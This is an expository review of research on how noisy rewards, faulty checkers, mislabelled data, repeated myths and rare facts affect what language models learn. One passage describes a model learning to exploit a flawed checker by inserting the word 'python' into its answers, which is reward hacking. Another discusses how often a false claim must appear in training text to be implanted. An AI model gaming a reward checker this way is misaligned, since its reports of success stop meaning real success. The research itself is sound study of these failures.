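In 2025, several papers reported that training a model with rewards works even when the rewards are worthless. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), Shao and colleagues rewarded answers from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Shao and colleagues also trained the model on answers they had selected for being wrong, and its accuracy came within 5 per cent of what they got from correct answers.

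A random reward can't teach mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. The model may have seen the test problems during training. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the same random and incorrect rewards that helped Qwen did little for Llama or made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen's internals to find how such rewards bring out memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model. It argues that under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

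Memorised tests probably don't fully explain why models improve when rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave a partly trained OLMo-2 model an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem, and rewarded its replies by coin toss. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. The training contained no real problems or meaningful rewards, so the model clearly hadn't learned any mathematics from it. Any study of noisy rewards therefore needs to show how much the model would have improved anyway.

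### The wrong labels that were right

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the dataset of wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 8 answers in a sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original dataset listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the right answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, compared them with the supposedly wrong ones, and refined the procedure by hand until they found no errors in a sample of 100. They removed 16.4 per cent of the dataset and kept 12,769 problems with answers that really were wrong.

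Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these wrong answers gave an accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct ones, with similar losses on two other sets of competition problems. The model did no better than one that Zhu and Kang rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It also solved fewer problems than the original model when both had several attempts. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100 per cent, and Zhu and Kang found no safe level.

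However, Qwen itself had produced these wrong answers, so they were not random and it could easily produce them again. During training, it earned an average reward 149 per cent higher for these answers than for correct ones. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation-bias loop, in which the model is rewarded for mistakes it already tends to make and stops trying alternatives.

Human errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

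### When a noisy checker still teaches

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out how bad a checker can be before training stops helping. A checker's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. The analysis depends on the difference between them:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect checker has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. If q is the share of all answers that pass, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/√(q(1 − q)). The direction of training therefore depends only on the sign of J. The probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

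dp/dt = −η · J/√(q(1 − q)) · p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the size of the training steps. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If J is negative, they take over. If p is exactly 1, so that the model never gives a right answer, nothing happens, because there is nothing for training to reinforce.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40 per cent of the time, and a poor checker passes 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. J, the difference between those two pass rates, is 0.5. The share of all answers that pass is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The average advantage is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = +0.6 for a right answer and (0.3 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.4 for a wrong one. The checker misjudges about a quarter of the answers, but training still favours right answers by a gap of 1.0. A perfect checker would give a gap of about 2.0, so learning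 with the poor checker is roughly half as fast. If a worse checker passed 30 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones, the advantages would be about −0.24 and +0.16, and the model would get worse with every step.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of their test problems. They flipped the checker's verdicts at random at various rates and ran each setting five times.

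| J | Wrong programs passed | Right programs failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training switches from improving the model to harming it where the analysis predicts. A small step from J = 0 to J = −0.1 took the model from a slight improvement to almost total failure, so the damage is not proportional to the change in J. In the two rows with J = 0.3, passing wrong programs did more harm than failing right ones. The formula can explain this when applied to the model's initial accuracy. The gap in average advantage is about 1.6 when the checker's only error is failing right programs and about 0.7 when its only error is passing wrong ones. When most attempts are wrong, a reward that only right answers receive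 stands out more.

The title claims that noise affects the rate of learning and not its fate, meaning that a model trained with a noisy checker should eventually reach the same accuracy as one with an accurate checker. The experiments were too short to show this, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge. In theory, the claim fails when developers penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, as they commonly do. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a noisier checker leaves it permanently giving more wrong answers.

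### Does the analysis fit the harm?

A wrong stored answer is very different from a random flip, so Zhu and Kang's results are only an apparent counterexample. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which 6 are right, 5 give the wrong answer 12, and 5 give other wrong answers. If the checker flips 40 per cent of its verdicts at random, TPR is 0.6, FPR is 0.4 and J is 0.2, so the model still learns. If the stored answer is 12, none of the right attempts pass and half of the wrong ones do, so J is −0.5. If the stored answer is 817, which the model never gives, no attempt passes, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

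In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label "active" if the model can produce that answer itself and "inactive" if it can't. Even inactive labels do harm, because they waste the problems they are attached to. After training on 800 problems, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 44.5 per cent on six mathematics tests when 10 per cent of the labels were inactive, and 36.1 per cent when half were. Yang and colleagues also found that the model at first improved almost as fast on mislabelled problems as on the others, because what it learned from correct labels carried over. They therefore repaired the data by replacing a label with the model's own most common answer when that answer was stable and becoming more frequent. With half of the labels inactive, this repair raised the average from 36.1 to 44.9 per cent.

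The sign of J explains why random flips are fairly harmless and wrong answers are worse, but it is less good at predicting how much worse. When every stored answer was wrong, J was negative or zero on every problem, so the model should have deteriorated badly. Instead it did about as well as the model that learned only to box its answers, presumably because it learned the same thing. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as the stored answers, J should have been close to zero, but accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 per cent below the untrained model's. One possible reason is that the method exaggerates rare chance matches. If just one answer in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is about 3.9.

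The two sides also found more similar losses than their titles suggest. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 instead of 75.9, which was taken as a sign of robustness. Zhu and Kang found a loss of just over 3 points on the same test with half the answers wrong, and called noise destructive. Tolerance varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on only 30 per cent of questions, although J was still 0.4.

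Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down, and that mistakes the model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In one experiment they describe, the checker worked properly except that it passed any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on simple arithmetic problems ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a reliable checker. Such a checker makes few mistakes at first because few answers contain the word, but each mistake makes the word more common, which leads to more mistakes. When the checker passed such answers only half the time, the model did not learn to use the word to pass.

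## Why consistent errors survive

Suppose that half of the algebra in a corpus expands a(b + c) correctly, as ab + ac, and the other half always expands it as ab + c. Both halves cover the same problems in the same layout. Because the false answers follow a consistent rule, a model can learn to predict them as easily as the true ones. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, which are one half for each expansion, so the training objective does not favor either rule. Any preference has to come from another difference, such as the true answers being more common, easier to predict from the question, or more consistent with the rest of the corpus.

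A model can learn the rule behind right answers, but random errors follow no rule, so they are harder to predict. Krestnikov measured how much this difference matters by training models on contradictory mathematics.

### One right solution and one wrong one

The training text contains 5,000 computer-generated problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong worked solution. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random slips, so 6x + 15 − 4x might come out as 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, they follow one false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov trained models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on each version and calculated the right solution's share of the probability:

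share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution the generator could have produced for that problem (about 12 on average for random slips). A model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50 per cent, however many forms the error could take.

| Parameters | Random errors, counting every possible error | Random errors, counting only the one in the text | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
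|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0 per cent of the probability to the right solution. The figure was 59.4 per cent on a second corpus, where each problem had either a right or a wrong solution. When the errors all followed a single false rule, the right solution had no advantage at any model size. Its share looked slightly lower until Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length, because the false ones were a little shorter on average.

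Small models put some of their probability on solutions that never appeared in training. Adding up the probabilities of a dozen wrong solutions includes all of it, so a small model can get a low figure without preferring mistakes. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors, the largest gave the right answer 99.7 per cent of the probability, but the smallest gave it only 64.1 per cent.

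### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the effect

Researchers usually compare the right answer with just one wrong one. The 86-million-parameter model looks far more truthful by that test, because it favoured the right solution in 87.4 per cent of pairs.

Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which of 12 errors to expect. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right solution and 0.5/12, or about 0.042, to each wrong one. The right solution is then more likely than any single wrong one and has 0.5/(0.5 + 0.042), or 92 per cent, of their combined probability. Yet the model has only copied the frequencies and has no preference for the truth. With N equally likely errors, this share is N/(N + 1), so an experimenter can inflate it by allowing more kinds of mistake. The log-likelihood difference between the right solution and a wrong one also grows with N.

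Krestnikov made this mistake in the first version of the work. In that experiment, each type of problem had between one and ten false rules, and each wrong solution followed one chosen at random. With one rule, the model favoured the right solution in 47 per cent of pairs. This rose to 79 per cent with two rules and 90 per cent with ten, which Krestnikov took as evidence that models filter out unpredictable errors. But the right solution's share of the total probability was 47.9 per cent with one rule, 47.8 with two and 38.7 with ten.

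Comparing pairs is still a reasonable guide to what a model will write. Under greedy decoding, the right answer only has to be more likely than each wrong answer separately, so scattered errors make it easier for the right answer to come out on top. The largest models solved 52.8 per cent of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5 per cent after training on one false rule. Most of the benefit of scattered errors may therefore come from picking the most likely answer during decoding, and very little from any preference learned in training.

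### Errors that a model can predict

In a later experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and varied the method of choosing among them for the training text. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. When the choice was random, the right answer's share was 55 to 57 per cent, and when the choice followed one consistent rule, it was 49 to 51 per cent. In a third version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten errors would appear, so a model could learn to predict the error. The right answer's share was then 43 to 45 per cent. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 48 to 49 per cent.

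These models still favoured the right answer over the wrong one that the text would have used, despite the share below 50 per cent. When only those two answers are compared, the right one held 64 to 72 per cent of the probability. For the 474-million-parameter model, the figures imply that about 43 per cent of the total probability went to the right answer, a little under a quarter to the expected wrong one, and about a third to other wrong answers. The model seems to have partly learned the pattern and become less confident in its arithmetic. Krestnikov accepts that lower confidence could explain the result. The experiment shows that the truth loses its small advantage when errors become predictable, but not that the advantage reverses.

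False rules can survive even if they don't agree with one another, as long as each error is predictable from its question. In one corpus, the answers to additions were one too high and the answers to subtractions were two too low, and the model favoured the right solution in 49 per cent of pairs, which is no better than chance.

Contradictions with other text may matter more. Krestnikov also built problems in which a result from one kind of mathematics had to agree with a check from another. The right solution then scored better in 70.9 per cent of pairs with the smallest model and 60.5 per cent with the largest. These figures come only from the flawed pairwise measure, so the real effect could be much smaller. But a real corpus contains many such checks, and they are one plausible reason a false system would be less likely to survive there.

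When one false rule is more common in the training data than the truth, a model tends to prefer the false rule. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred it in 72 per cent of pairs, and at 80 per cent it preferred it in 90 per cent. The pairwise measure is fair here because the error has only one form. Random errors have less influence. With four random errors for every right solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the right one 36 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent that frequency alone would predict.

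### What Krestnikov withdrew, and one exception

Krestnikov originally explained the results by compression. Lowering the next-token loss amounts to finding a shorter description of the text, and a false rule needs describing only once, whereas random errors need describing one by one. If that were the reason, the model should give more probability to the right answer as the false rule gets more complicated. Krestnikov tested this with rules that added an offset to a product, taken from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. In the largest model, the right answer's share was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent respectively, so it did not rise with longer tables.

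Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that models penalise falsehoods according to their complexity. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models of every size prefer the truth and that consistent errors push the truth below an even share. Compression remains in the paper's title, but only as the idea that motivated the work.

The table with a single entry is an exception to the main finding. Its error is as consistent as possible, because every first product is wrong by the same amount, yet the right answer's share was 55.6 per cent in the largest model and 62.6 per cent in the smallest. Krestnikov has no explanation. This may be because the false answer takes an extra step, since a model has to work out the right product before it can add the offset.

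One author did all of this work, mostly on artificial mathematics and with models far smaller than commercial ones. The nine-point advantage against random errors is less certain, because at the original sizes it appeared on both corpora only at 86 million parameters. The lack of any advantage against a consistent rule is better supported, because it follows from the loss formula and, with that one exception, held at every size. It also held on the Wikipedia paragraphs with every "France" changed to "Japan", where models favoured the true version in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs.

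### Misconceptions that many people share

Popular misconceptions are less systematic than a false rule of algebra, but they often have one standard wrong answer that appears on many pages. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used "imitative falsehood" to mean a false answer that is likely given the training text, and they wrote 817 questions to provoke such answers. To produce 437 of these, they tested candidate questions on GPT-3, a large model from 2020, and discarded any that it consistently got right. The best model they tested answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully. The human baseline was 94 per cent, but it comes from a single participant, who had internet access.

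Larger models generally gave less truthful answers. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized version of GPT-3 answered that it will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. A model that fits its training text more closely will also reproduce more of that text's myths. Part of the trend comes from the scoring, because "No comment" counted as truthful and smaller models gave less informative answers. But larger models also did worse when they only had to choose from a list of answers. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions doesn't explain the trend.

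Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes scattered mistakes but can't remove one that most sources share.

### How current models do on such questions

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, Lin, Chua and Evans released a version of TruthfulQA in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer (*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*). They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was probably close to human performance, while the open models they tested did less well.

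One reason for the improvement is training after pretraining. Lin and colleagues found that simply instructing GPT-3 to be truthful helped, and they expected similar benefits from fine-tuning. Better pretraining text may be another reason. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared benchmark scores for 63 models without such fine-tuning. In one family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on ordinary web text, truthfulness scores fell as common-sense reasoning scores rose, with an almost perfect correlation. Among larger models from several families, the two improved together. The Phi and Qwen3 families, whose developers curated their data more heavily, showed no such decline at any size tested.

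Amin's evidence is correlational, and Qwen's developers changed more than the data between generations. Amin also extends the pattern to 34 leading commercial models, but the regression in a companion paper, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), relates coding scores to science scores, so it is not evidence about misconceptions.

Some of the apparent progress may not be real. TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that models have trained on them. Many of the true answers can also be identified without reading the questions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules could score 79.6 per cent this way on the original multiple-choice version. The new version has the same fault, but milder. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging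 by the Cover*, scored 68.9 per cent on it using six features of the answers, such as their length and number of negations. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the true answers and none of the false ones, because the correct answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens.

A classifier trained to detect truth can learn to detect such a pattern instead. Namjoo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of several language models, using TruthfulQA's answers as examples of true and false statements. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer used the negations and hedges typical of a debunking. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly 26.7 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. Training it on a cleaned set of answers raised its accuracy to 45.0 per cent. Truthfulness probes are open to the same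 error because they learn from labelled statements in much the same way.

Newer tests give mixed results. *LiveFact* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 news claims with evidence that contradicted them. The model accepted only 3 of 1,390 false claims, and most of its errors came from declining to give a verdict. But this tests how well a model reads evidence, not whether it learned misconceptions in training. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), people did significantly better than language models on 18 items about autism. The models were better on myths that scientists have widely debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, and worse on others, such as the claim that autistic people have no empathy. We would expect this if models overcome a myth mainly when its correction is also common in the training text. However, the human participants may have been unusually well informed, since about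 a fifth of them had a close relationship with an autistic person.

A model that answers correctly may still retain the misconception. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) prompted several leading models to argue for or against conspiracy theories. The models substantially changed people's beliefs in both directions, though GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for the theories. The other models had evidently retained the arguments for each theory well enough to use them, and instructions determined which side they took.

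### Machine-written text as a source of shared mistakes

A thousand web pages written by one language model tend to share the same mistakes, though they may look like a thousand sources. As such pages spread, later models train on them. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models gradually lose information about the original data when each generation trains on the output of the last. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes this result, known as model collapse, and several ways to prevent it.

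Sampling alone is enough to cause it. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions an obscure fact, and each model writes 1,000 pages to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and once it has disappeared no later model can recover it. More generally, if a claim has probability p and each generation trains on n pages, sampling adds an error with variance

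p(1 − p)/n

every time. Nothing pulls the model back towards the original data, so after ten generations the total variance is nearly ten times as large. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk of the model's parameters. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the end point, "total collapse", as a model that puts all of its probability on a single token.

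Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new text usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. They confirmed that models degrade when machine-written data replaces the original data, but found that they don't when it is added to the original. They also proved, for a simplified model, that the error then stays below a fixed limit. The same reasoning applies to the example above. If every generation adds n pages, the newest batch is only 1/k of the total at step k, so it adds a variance of only p(1 − p)/(nk²). The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total variance stays below about 1.64 times that of the original sample.

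This calculation assumes that models sample at a temperature of 1, which reproduces their learned probabilities without bias. At lower temperatures, their output over-represents whatever is already most common. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse, and low temperature should have a similar effect on a shared mistake. In an invented example, 55 per cent of human-written pages about a subject repeat a myth and 45 per cent state the truth. Each model fits its data perfectly and samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds of repeating the myth rather than stating the truth.

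| What each new model trains on | Pages repeating the myth after four rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's pages | 96% | 100% |
| All pages so far, with an equal batch added each round | 64% | approaches 100% |
| Half new human pages, half the previous model's | 64% | about 69% |

Accumulating text slows the growth of the myth but doesn't stop it, because human pages become an ever smaller share of the total. A constant supply of human text does stop the growth, but the myth remains more common than it is in the human text. If the truth had started with 55 per cent, the same process would have favoured it.

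Researchers still disagree about how much protection real data gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and machine-written data are mixed. It also cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion of machine-written data can cause collapse, and models need a high enough proportion of real data to remain stable. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an error can stay below a fixed limit and still be larger than it would be without machine-written text.

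A model's average error can also hide the spread of a particular falsehood. If a myth grew from 55 to 69 per cent of the pages on one subject, the model's loss on the whole corpus would barely change. Under greedy decoding, the model would repeat the myth every time at either percentage, and adding more human text containing the same myth would not change its answer.

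## How often a fact must appear to be learned

The calculations about votes and myths assumed that a model had fitted its training text perfectly. That assumption is roughly right for a myth that appears on thousands of pages. But a model usually has to be trained on a fact many times before it can repeat it, and most facts don't appear that often. Researchers therefore count a fact's exposures, which are its occurrences in the training text, in any wording.

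A few subjects get most of the exposures. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted the mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining text of OLMo-2-13B. A few, including the United States and France, appeared very often, and the great majority far less often.

### Rare facts in web text

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were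 10,000.

People who could see the background text did best on questions about rare subjects, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained a second one after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions, which removed about 30 per cent of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that many documents had supported, but only slightly worse on those that few had supported, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly either.

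Their counts overstate the number of exposures, since a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers checked 300 documents by hand, only 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoided this problem by inserting invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

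These figures are averages, and individual facts vary a lot. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models sometimes forget facts with more than 1,000 mentions and learn others with ten or fewer. Part of the reason may be when each fact appears in training.

### Two bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information a model can store. They generated biographies of invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. None of these details can be guessed from the others, so the information in a biography is easy to calculate. The university, one of 300, contributes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and the whole biography contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

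Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. The biographies of a million people contain 47.6 million bits, so a model would need about 24 million parameters to hold them after 1,000 exposures and about 48 million after 100.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Real models of that size store far less knowledge, presumably because most facts in an encyclopedia get far fewer than 1,000 exposures and because the parameters are also used for things other than storing facts.

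The exposures also need to vary in wording. In the main experiments, each fact appeared in many different sentences. The model stored slightly less when it instead read a single fixed biography of each person 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that a model trained this way can recite the text but answer almost no questions about it.

Larger models know more obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91 per cent of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although smaller models have been catching up quickly on reasoning tests. A reasoning method can be made more efficient, whereas a fact such as the founding year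 of an obscure museum has to be stored. The fit probably overstates the relationship a little, because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

### Junk text and source tags

Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed useful biographies with junk in a ratio of 1 to 7. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, written in the same way. Each of these people appeared less than once on average during training, so the model had no real chance of learning about them. Each useful fact still got its full number of exposures.

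| Other text in the mixture | Exposures to each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| 7/8 junk | 100 | one twentieth |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | one third |
| 7/8 junk | 600 | two thirds |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | about three quarters |
| 7/8 junk, with a tag on useful text | 100 | half |
| 7/8 junk, with a tag on useful text | 300 | the same |
| 7/8 repetitive text about 1,000 people | 100 | the same |

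This loss is far greater than the one random tokens caused in the Peking University experiments, even allowing for the larger share of junk here. This is probably because a junk biography, unlike gibberish, looks just like a useful one. The model keeps adjusting its parameters to fit biographies of people who never appear again, and those adjustments interfere with what it has learned about the others. Repetitive text does no harm because it contains so little to learn.

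The tag was a special token at the start of every useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every paragraph from Wikipedia. Nobody told the model what the tag meant, but it evidently learned that tagged text was worth remembering, which cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold. (Whether a tag also makes a model trust one source over another is a separate matter.)

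The junk did harm because it consisted of one-off details, like the serial numbers of products on shopping sites. None of it was false, so a filter that removed only errors would have kept all of it.

The recovery was also uneven, with useful knowledge increasing almost sevenfold between 100 and 300 exposures. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) likewise found that learning jumps at certain thresholds, both as a model gets larger and as useful text makes up more of the mixture. A modest change in the mixture can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on whether it crosses a threshold.

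### A law for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked each of 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from energy and health to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated service compared the title, authors, year and other details of each reference with library databases, and another language model judged whether it was relevant. Multiplying the two scores gives a quality between 0 and 1, which roughly follows

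quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. It stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text, which the researchers couldn't inspect. The function σ, also used in truthfulness probes, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fitted values are α = 1.48 for the effect of model size, β = 0.46 for the effect of frequency, and γ = −5.19, a constant that sets the overall level.

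Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all of which use every parameter for every token. It explains about 60 per cent of the variation in quality. Size alone explains 42.1 per cent, and frequency adds 17.8 percentage points.

OpenAlex lists about 1,222,665 works on climate change and 32 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the sum inside σ for climate change is

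1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 6.087 − 5.19 ≈ 0.34

so the predicted quality is about 0.58. For rural school dropout it is

1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 1.505 − 5.19 ≈ −1.77

which gives about 0.15. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Parameters | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
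| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

A model would need about 1.9 trillion parameters to do as well on the rare topic as a 70-billion-parameter model does on climate change. We can check the forecast in the last row against DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and which Smith and colleagues did not use in the fit. It scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly as predicted, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Unlike the fitted models, it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

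Smith and colleagues attribute the formula to interference between facts. A model has to store more facts than it has separate directions in its internal space, so the facts overlap. Facts that appear more often leave a stronger signal, and larger models have more room, which reduces the noise from overlap. The data are consistent with this explanation but would also be consistent with others.

When a fact appears too rarely for a model to learn it, the model substitutes something common. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B listed a first author named Smith on all 24 topics. The models probably did not copy these false statements from the training text.

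The comparison between topics isn't entirely fair. On climate change, a model can name any ten of more than a million works and will probably pick famous ones, whereas ten references on rural school dropout are almost a third of the catalogue's works on that topic. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S doesn't separate the number of facts in a topic from how often each one appears. Their citation data are better evidence for the effect of frequency. The works that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model had learned papers that were less famous.

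Frequency may also stop mattering once a model has seen every fact often enough. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that named the wrong capital for a country and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models were more likely to give the right answer anyway if the country was frequently mentioned, but this pattern disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as the older Pythia models in the study, so their training data may have covered even the most obscure country well enough. The frequency estimates, which came from a public word list, may also not match Qwen's training text.

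### Why errors about rare subjects do more damage

The effect of a repeated error depends on how often the correct fact appears. Suppose ten web pages give the same wrong opening year for a bridge, and a model fits the text perfectly. If the bridge is famous and 10,000 other pages give the right year, the model gives the wrong year a probability of 0.1 per cent, and greedy decoding never produces it. If it is a village bridge and only five other pages give the right year, that probability rises to 67 per cent, and greedy decoding always produces the wrong year.

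A real model may learn neither year for the village bridge from only 15 exposures. It will then guess a plausible year, and the ten wrong pages will have made little difference to its accuracy. A falsehood is most dangerous when it appears often enough to be learned and the truth does not. With 500 pages for the wrong year and five for the right one, the model would probably learn the wrong year as firmly as any other fact. The number of documents needed to implant a false claim also depends on how plausible the claim is.

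This reasoning combines frequency calculations with experiments on true or invented facts. None of those experiments compared the effects of planting the same errors in common and rare subjects.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues proved that even error-free text leads a model to make false statements, and the number of exposures also helps to explain why. In the most recent version of this argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that hallucination is "not purely garbage-in garbage-out". They argue that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

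The argument relies on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps because the only source is an obituary. Turing's method estimates that the next such statement has about a 200/1,000, or 20 per cent, chance of concerning somebody new. A birthday follows no pattern, so for a new person the model can only guess and will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

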